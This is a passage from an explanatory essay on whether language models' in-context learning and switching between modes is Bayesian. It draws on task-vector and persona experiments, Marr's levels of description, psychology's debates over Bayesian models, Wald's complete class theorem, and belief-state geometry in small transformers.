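This pattern is a *double dissociation*, meaning that each intervention damages one ability and largely spares the other. Suppressing random directions outside the plane reduced performance by only 2–3%. The search for directions used no data from the major tasks, so it did nothing directly to preserve performance on them.

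Ordinary ablation removes a component, but Yan and colleagues subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the component they wanted to suppress, which reversed it. That can put a network into states it never normally reaches, and probably explains how some losses could exceed 100%. The researchers also searched only directions outside the plane, so the right angle between those directions and the plane is not itself a finding. The figures are averages over middle layers, and the separation breaks down in the last layers.

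The directions for new tasks contain much of the information needed to estimate a task's probabilities. In the last layer of the dice network, the frequencies of the sides so far explained 88% of the variation along these directions. In the Markov-chain network, the frequencies with which each symbol had followed the current one explained 75%. Induction heads can supply counts of which symbols followed the current one, and smoothing those counts gives the Bayesian prediction for an unknown chain.

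The two modes can therefore both be consistent with Bayesian inference. Suppose a learner's prior gives 90% to three known dice and 10% to some other die. If each roll is twice as likely under "some other die", the odds in favour of the known dice fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 16 after four rolls and 9 to 1,024 after ten. The learner shifts from choosing among the known dice to estimating a new one from counts, using the same rule throughout. A network could carry out these two parts in different regions of its activation space. To show that it does, researchers would have to check that its reliance on each region follows these odds as the prompt grows.

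### Brackets and long histories

With the dice and the Markov chains, a learner can compress a long sequence into a few numbers without losing anything useful. Yan and colleagues also tried data without such a compact summary. They chose a hidden string from the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, and scattered its brackets among random digits, keeping them in order.

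The network reached a nearly optimal loss, but its hidden states did not settle as the definition of a task vector requires. At positions where a bracket had to match a distant one, the hidden string and the three most recent brackets explained almost none of the variation in hidden states. The number of brackets still open left 58–84% of it unexplained. The full series of brackets up to that point left only about 3% unexplained, so the network was keeping track of the whole history.

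The network still predicted well, so the failure counts against the proposed code, not against Bayesian prediction. The code still worked in Markov chains whose next symbol depended on up to ten earlier ones, which suggests that it fails when the relevant history has no fixed length. Parts of ordinary text may also lack a fixed-length history. A plot or an argument often depends on what came much earlier and in what order, whereas a list of statements by one character can be reordered without much loss.

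### Word tasks and characters in language models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They used 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French, and paired each with an unnatural variant, such as giving the first letter of a word or writing the answer backwards. After one example, the shares in a mixture of five task vectors identified the correct task at about chance level, but after four examples they did so at least 97% of the time in every model.

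For the unnatural variants, the hidden states were mostly outside the space of the 12 task vectors, as in the small networks. Gemma 3 4B was an exception, although it was the most accurate of the 12 models on the ordinary tasks. Hidden states for a familiar task might also fall outside this space if the task was not among the 12 used to define it, so being outside it doesn't establish that a model treats a task as new.

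In Yan and colleagues' persona test, which expressed Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states as mixtures of three characters' vectors, the share of a psychopathic character grew with the number of its statements in the prompt:

| Statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the matching character | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The other two characters behaved similarly, and so did a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. There is still no exact posterior to compare with these shares.

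We also learn little from the two ends of the curve. At the start, the three prompts are identical, so the method guarantees equal shares. At the other end, the researchers built each character's vector from prompts with 128 statements, so a share near one means that a 128-statement prompt resembles other 128-statement prompts by the same character. This shows that the representation carries over to new statements, but not that it is a belief.

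The middle of the curve is more informative, and does not look like a simple posterior. The first statement multiplied the odds of the matching character against each alternative by about 4/3. If the next 15 had done the same, the probability after 16 statements would have been about 98%, but the share was only 60%. For the curve to be a posterior, later statements would have to count for less and less, as they do in Bigelow and colleagues' equation.

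In another experiment, Yan and colleagues mixed 32 statements, some by the psychopathic character and the rest by one interested in science, and found that the psychopathic share rose almost in proportion to the number of psychopathic statements. They take this as evidence of graded beliefs. But if a single speaker had made all the statements, a split of 24 to eight would give a posterior of about 99%, not 75%, at the same odds of 4/3 per statement. A running average of the statements would explain the proportional result more naturally. A Bayesian could reply that the model infers a speaker with both traits and estimates how strong each one is, but this changes the question from which character is speaking to what blend of the two the speaker is.

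In the question-and-answer format that Bigelow and colleagues used, with five characters, the matching share levelled off at about 0.7. Its correlation with the log odds of the answers that fit the character was 0.92. The share is therefore related to behaviour, though any two quantities that grow with the number of examples will tend to correlate. Yan and colleagues suggest that the share stays lower in this format because some answers carry little information. For example, if a statement suits only one of the five characters, a No rules out that character but doesn't distinguish among the other four.

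All this evidence from pretrained models is observational. Yan and colleagues measured hidden states without changing them and left steering along the character vectors to future work. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, intervened in a pretrained model. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples shared a factual relation, and corrupted versions in which the relation was no longer consistent. Copying about 70 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions from the uncorrupted prompt into the corrupted one restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the other dimensions restored none. Copying in the state for a different relation shifted the answers to that relation.

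Their experiment shows that a small part of the hidden state can carry most of the recoverable information about the task, but it does not test whether that part holds probabilities. To test this, researchers would need to set a language model's state to a chosen mixture of two characters, as Yan and colleagues did with dice, and check whether each character's answers appear with the intended probability.

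## Rival explanations or different levels of description?

Bayesian inference and induction heads can both explain the same switch if they answer different questions about it. David Marr's three levels of description separate such questions. The *computational* level covers what a system does and why its answer is a good one, the *algorithmic* level covers the procedure it follows, and the *implementational* level covers the components that carry out the procedure. In a language model, the implementational level is strictly the chips, but researchers usually count attention heads and layers as part of it.

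Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, borrow Marr's example of bird flight. Aerodynamics explains why a moving wing holds a bird up, but it doesn't specify the bones and muscles, except that they must move the wing in the right way. A physicist's model of flight and a biologist's model of the wing can both be correct, and each should be judged against other models of its own kind. On the *compatibilist* view of mode switching, Bayes' rule describes the inference a language model performs, as aerodynamics describes flight, and the heads and vectors are the mechanism that carries it out, like the wing.

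Parts that look nothing like Bayes' rule can produce Bayesian answers. Griffiths and colleagues cite a model of human memory by Shi and others, in which people store past cases and activate each one according to its similarity to what they now see. In the earlier ghost-story example, a reader might remember 100 documents, five of them ghost stories and 95 news reports. Each clue triples the activation of every ghost story. After three clues, each ghost story has an activation of 27 and each news report has 1, so ghost stories hold 135 of the total of 230, or 59%, the same posterior that Bayes' rule gave. The reader never stored a prior of 5%, and never calculates 59% either if each remembered document contributes to the next-word prediction in proportion to its activation.

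### Three claims in one phrase

"The model is Bayesian" can mean at least three things, and mechanisms threaten them in different ways.

| Claim | What it requires | A mechanism that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The model's probabilities match those of a Bayesian with a stated prior | A copying head that exaggerates whichever answer is ahead |
| Encoding | Researchers can read the posterior from the hidden states | A code that holds only the most probable task, or a network that rereads the examples for every question and keeps no summary |
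| Causal | Later layers use that encoding, so changing it changes the output as a different posterior would | A readable posterior that the output bypasses |

Agarwal and colleagues explicitly limit their conclusion to the output claim, which took two checks to support. They first compared the network's uncertainty with that of the exact posterior. Two forecasts can be equally uncertain but favor opposite outcomes, as 90% Yes and 90% No do, so they also compared the full distributions. The average divergence was below 0.001 nats in both tasks where they did this. An induction circuit with suitable smoothing could pass the same test on a suitable task, so finding one would not contradict the output claim.

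The main evidence for the encoding claim comes from *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai et al., 2024), which reports that a linear readout of the hidden states recovers the probabilities of a text generator's unseen states. Correct outputs do not guarantee this result, because two different beliefs can give the same next-token prediction, and a transformer can look back at the earlier tokens when the difference starts to matter. The readout's simplicity is important because the posterior is a function of the prompt, so a powerful enough classifier could compute it from the raw tokens whether or not the network had done so.

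Supporting the causal claim requires an intervention, such as Yan and colleagues' experiments on mixtures of task vectors in small networks. The format-independent concept vectors described by Opiełka and colleagues suggest that a tidy representation may have little effect on its own.

Psychologists have made a similar distinction about human minds. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, distinguish *methodological* Bayesians, who use Bayes' rule as a benchmark for behaviour, from *theoretical* Bayesians, who believe the mind carries out something close to the calculation. They argue that the theoretical view is true only if the mind stores priors, estimates likelihoods from the evidence, and multiplies the two for several hypotheses. The reader who remembers 100 documents gives perfect answers without meeting these conditions. Griffiths and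 colleagues doubt that anyone holds the theoretical view in such a strict form.

Bigelow and colleagues cite Marr and apply the idea of belief updating to both behaviour and internal representations. This is a bolder claim than the compatibilist one, and evidence about hidden states can count against it.

### Priors chosen after the fact

The claim that a language model's outputs match Bayesian inference is informative only if the prior and likelihood are chosen independently of the answers they are meant to explain. Otherwise, every language model counts as Bayesian, because its predictions always follow by Bayes' rule from the probabilities it assigns to whole texts.

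Bowers and Davis found less extreme versions of this in psychology. One involves an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. Weiss and colleagues explained it with a prior that favours slow speeds and matters more when the evidence is poor, but they admitted they had no direct evidence for that prior. Later experiments found that people often *over*estimate fast speeds at low contrast. Two defenders of the theory replied that such data would fit a prior that rises again at high speeds. Bowers and Davis object that the only reason for the new prior was the result it had to explain.

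Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, make the related complaint that researchers seldom measured the environment their priors were supposed to describe, and seldom used data about mental processes to narrow the choice of model. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that researchers can choose which tasks to report and which of several Bayesian models to fit to each.

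Griffiths and colleagues reply that critics treat a framework as if it were a model with a specific prior, which can be wrong. They say a framework, such as the germ theory of disease, can only be fruitful or not. They add that connectionist models involve just as many free choices, and that these choices are at least explicit in Bayesian models. Some studies also measured the prior beforehand, including one that collected the real distributions of the everyday quantities people had to predict. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues deny that the school Jones and Love attack exists, since Bayesians do care about algorithms and brains. Bowers and Davis reply in turn that, whatever researchers say about frameworks, in practice they treat a good fit as evidence that people are close to optimal.

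I think Griffiths and colleagues are right about frameworks, but their defence has a price.

The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian is a general framework until someone specifies the latent variable, the prior and the likelihood. No result can refute the framework itself, so a single good fit does little to support it.

Some of this dispute changes when the subject is a language model. Psychologists have to guess at the environment that shaped the mind, but a model's training text is a record of its environment, and in small experiments the researchers write the sources themselves. It is therefore fair to ask for a prior fixed in advance, though supplying one isn't simple, because Raventós and colleagues' networks acted on a broader prior than their training tasks supplied. Explanations by purpose are also better supported for models, because pretraining minimises a loss that somebody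 wrote down, whereas for a brain they rest on what natural selection might have favoured. Researchers can also record and change every activation in a model, so a Bayesian has less excuse for leaving the algorithm unspecified.

Griffiths and colleagues' argument from coherence applies less well to language models. They point out that a mind made of separate tricks might believe both that Berlin is larger than Hamburg because it is a capital and that capitals are generally smaller than other cities. Because the rules of probability keep beliefs consistent, they consider a Bayesian analysis of perception and thought close to inevitable. But language models fail some consistency tests, including the martingale tests, so their coherence has to be measured, not assumed.

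### What the complete class theorem adds

A theorem from statistics can seem to settle the question in favour of the Bayesian explanation. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) considered rules that turn data into decisions. A rule's *risk* is its expected loss in a given state of the world, and a Bayes rule minimises the average risk under some prior. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, for any other rule there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no higher in any state of the world.

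Suppose "Arr" appears in 80% of pirate texts and 10% of other texts, and a rule must classify a text as pirate or other, with all errors equally bad.

| Rule | Errors on pirate texts | Errors on other texts | Prior probability of a pirate that makes it a Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "pirate" only after "Arr" | 20% | 10% | 11% to 82% |
| Always say "pirate" | 0% | 100% | Above 82% |
| Never say "pirate" | 100% | 0% | Below 11% |
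| Say "pirate" only without "Arr" | 80% | 90% | None |

The upper boundary is the prior p at which a pirate and another writer are equally likely even without an "Arr", where 0.2p = 0.9(1 − p). The bottom rule is *inadmissible*, because the top rule makes fewer errors on both kinds of text. The other three are admissible, and each is optimal under some prior. Two of them ignore the text, so even a model that context could never switch would count as Bayesian in this sense. The theorem is therefore no evidence that a model weighs clues. The online essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* argues that a rule can meet Wald's standard and still perform badly.

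*What is value*, a paper on decision theory and the brain, states the result for admissible rules and notes that more than one pair of prior and cost function may fit the same behaviour. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* extends it to any behaviour, including pathological behaviour. That extension holds only if the cost function can be chosen freely as well as the prior, since someone who wanted to be wrong would choose the worst rule. Pretraining fixes the cost as log loss, so someone explaining a language model as Bayesian can adjust only the prior.

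Even with the loss function fixed, the theorem does not cover everything that real models do. When the order of the examples carries no information, an order-sensitive model is like the bottom rule in that another predictor does better whatever the source. Averaging the model's own predictions over all orders gives such a predictor.

Wald's theorem also bears, at most, on the output claim, because it doesn't show what happens inside a system. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) shows that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility theory and still always choose *as if* maximising expected utility. Similarly, a network could behave as if it had a prior when nothing in it encodes one.

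### What a named part leaves unexplained

Griffiths and colleagues make the opposite criticism of mechanistic accounts, arguing that even if scientists identified every process behind human behaviour, we would still want to know why the mind uses those processes and not others. They doubt that anyone could understand a pocket calculator without realising that it does arithmetic.

We can identify the ten heads that supply GPT-J's antonym vector without knowing why training produced them, or whether a new prompt will need one example or six. Similarly, an experimenter can use a persona direction to push a model towards a pirate's voice, but can't predict from the direction alone how far the next line of pirate talk will push the model.

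This charge is fair when an explanation only labels a mechanism, but much weaker when it describes the mechanism completely. If we knew everything that determines an attention head's output, we could calculate when the model would switch modes. Griffiths and colleagues themselves expect a correct mechanistic model to fit behaviour better than a correct functional one, because only the mechanistic model can account for departures from the ideal solution.

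We also can't predict from the function alone which systems will fail. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks, a network read 16 pairs of arbitrary symbols and then had to give the partner of one of those symbols. Bayes' rule gives the same ideal answer for every kind of network, so only the architecture can explain which ones find it. A transformer got 100% right and an LSTM 0.5%, about chance. Mamba, a newer design that, like the LSTM, carries a running state, reached 97.8% after longer training. Agarwal and colleagues explain the gap between the transformer and the LSTM by how each uses the earlier pairs. The transformer can look up any pair after the question arrives, whereas the LSTM must compress all of them into a fixed-size summary beforehand.

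### Deriving the mechanism from the ideal

A more satisfying account would start from the ideal calculation, add the limits of attention and derive what the heads should do. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) did this for a generator called Mess3. It has three hidden states, each with its own most likely token. At every step, it moves to each of the other two states with probability x, then, with probability α, emits the most likely token for the state it is in.

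An exact Bayesian updates recursively, so the effect of each token depends on the belief that the earlier tokens produced. One layer of attention cannot work this way. It handles all positions at once and adds up what each of them offers, and each position has information only about its own token. The closest it can come is a sum of separate corrections:

belief = π + Σ [P(state now | this token alone) − π]

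Here π is the belief before any tokens, which is one third for each state. In Mess3, a token's correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x with every step into the past. For α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, one of the settings that Piotrowski and colleagues used, the factor is 0.55. If the same token keeps appearing, the probability of the state that favours it should develop as follows:

| Repeats of the token | Exact posterior | Sum of separate corrections |
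|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 79% | 83% |
| 4 | 81% | 87% |
| Very many | 82% | 93% |

The sum is too high because it counts each token as if it were the only evidence. When states last longer, the sum can even exceed 100%, so it isn't always a valid probability. With x = 0.05, three repeats would give 102%.

Piotrowski and colleagues then examined one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The attention weights fell with distance at about the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The vectors that the head copied pointed towards the three corners of a triangle, one for each token. Just after attention, the hidden states formed the pattern of the constrained sum, visibly different from that of the exact posterior. The feed-forward block then changed this pattern into that of the exact posterior. In these networks, the encoding claim is therefore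 approximately true only at the end of the layer, not halfway through it.

They also predicted that a single attention head could not make the right corrections for generators that rarely stay in one state. If x is 0.4, the generator stays in the same state only 20% of the time, so a token that points to a state now is evidence against that state one step later. The factor 1 − 3x is then −0.2, and the corrections alternate in sign with distance. A single head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights cannot be negative. In the experiments, networks with one head represented the belief states incompletely and performed worse, and adding a second head corrected this. One head handled the even distances and the other the odd ones, and their outputs pointed in opposite directions.

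Both descriptions were needed to explain the second head, since Bayes' rule alone would not have predicted the need for it and an inventory of heads would not have explained its function. But the derivation's fit after attention was close only for α between about 0.2 and 0.6, and the details of the correspondence break down when the first layer has many heads. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the final bending without deriving it, and they leave open why gradient descent finds these circuits. Mess3 is also far simpler than language, and nobody has yet derived how a large model should deviate from Bayes' rule when it takes on a character.

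### When talk of levels hides a conflict

Two accounts can describe the same model at different levels only if they predict the same probabilities. A smoothed induction circuit gives the same probabilities as Bayesian inference about an unknown table of which token follows which. It doesn't match Bayesian inference about who is speaking, because it counts ten repeats of one pirate sentence as ten observations, while inference about the speaker would give the repeats less weight. Where the circuit and speaker inference give different probabilities, a model's prediction can match at most one of them, so they are rival explanations.

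Clear prompts can conceal such disagreements. After ten unambiguous antonym pairs, a model that represents only the most probable task will predict the same word as one that represents a full posterior over tasks. Only an ambiguous prompt can distinguish them. Results from clear prompts alone therefore don't show that the explanations are compatible.

A Bayesian can reasonably attribute a model's departures from Bayesian inference to its architecture if they are predictable from the architecture's limits, as they were from the shortage of attention heads in Mess3. But if a Bayesian attributes order effects to "implementation" without specifying which orders should make predictions worse, and by how much, those effects can't count as evidence against the theory. Choosing a prior after seeing the results creates the same problem.

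Whether the additive equation for steering and context conflicts with other explanations depends on how it is interpreted. As a summary of a model's answers, it is compatible with many mechanisms. Bigelow and colleagues also interpret it as a description of belief inside the network, which could conflict with the coin-toss experiments of Li, Wu and colleagues, where the effect of a vector added once mostly faded in two smaller models. If a character vector faded in the same way, the equation could still fit the answers under constant steering without any lasting change in the model's belief. Marr's levels could not reconcile the two findings, because both would be about what the same hidden states carry forward.
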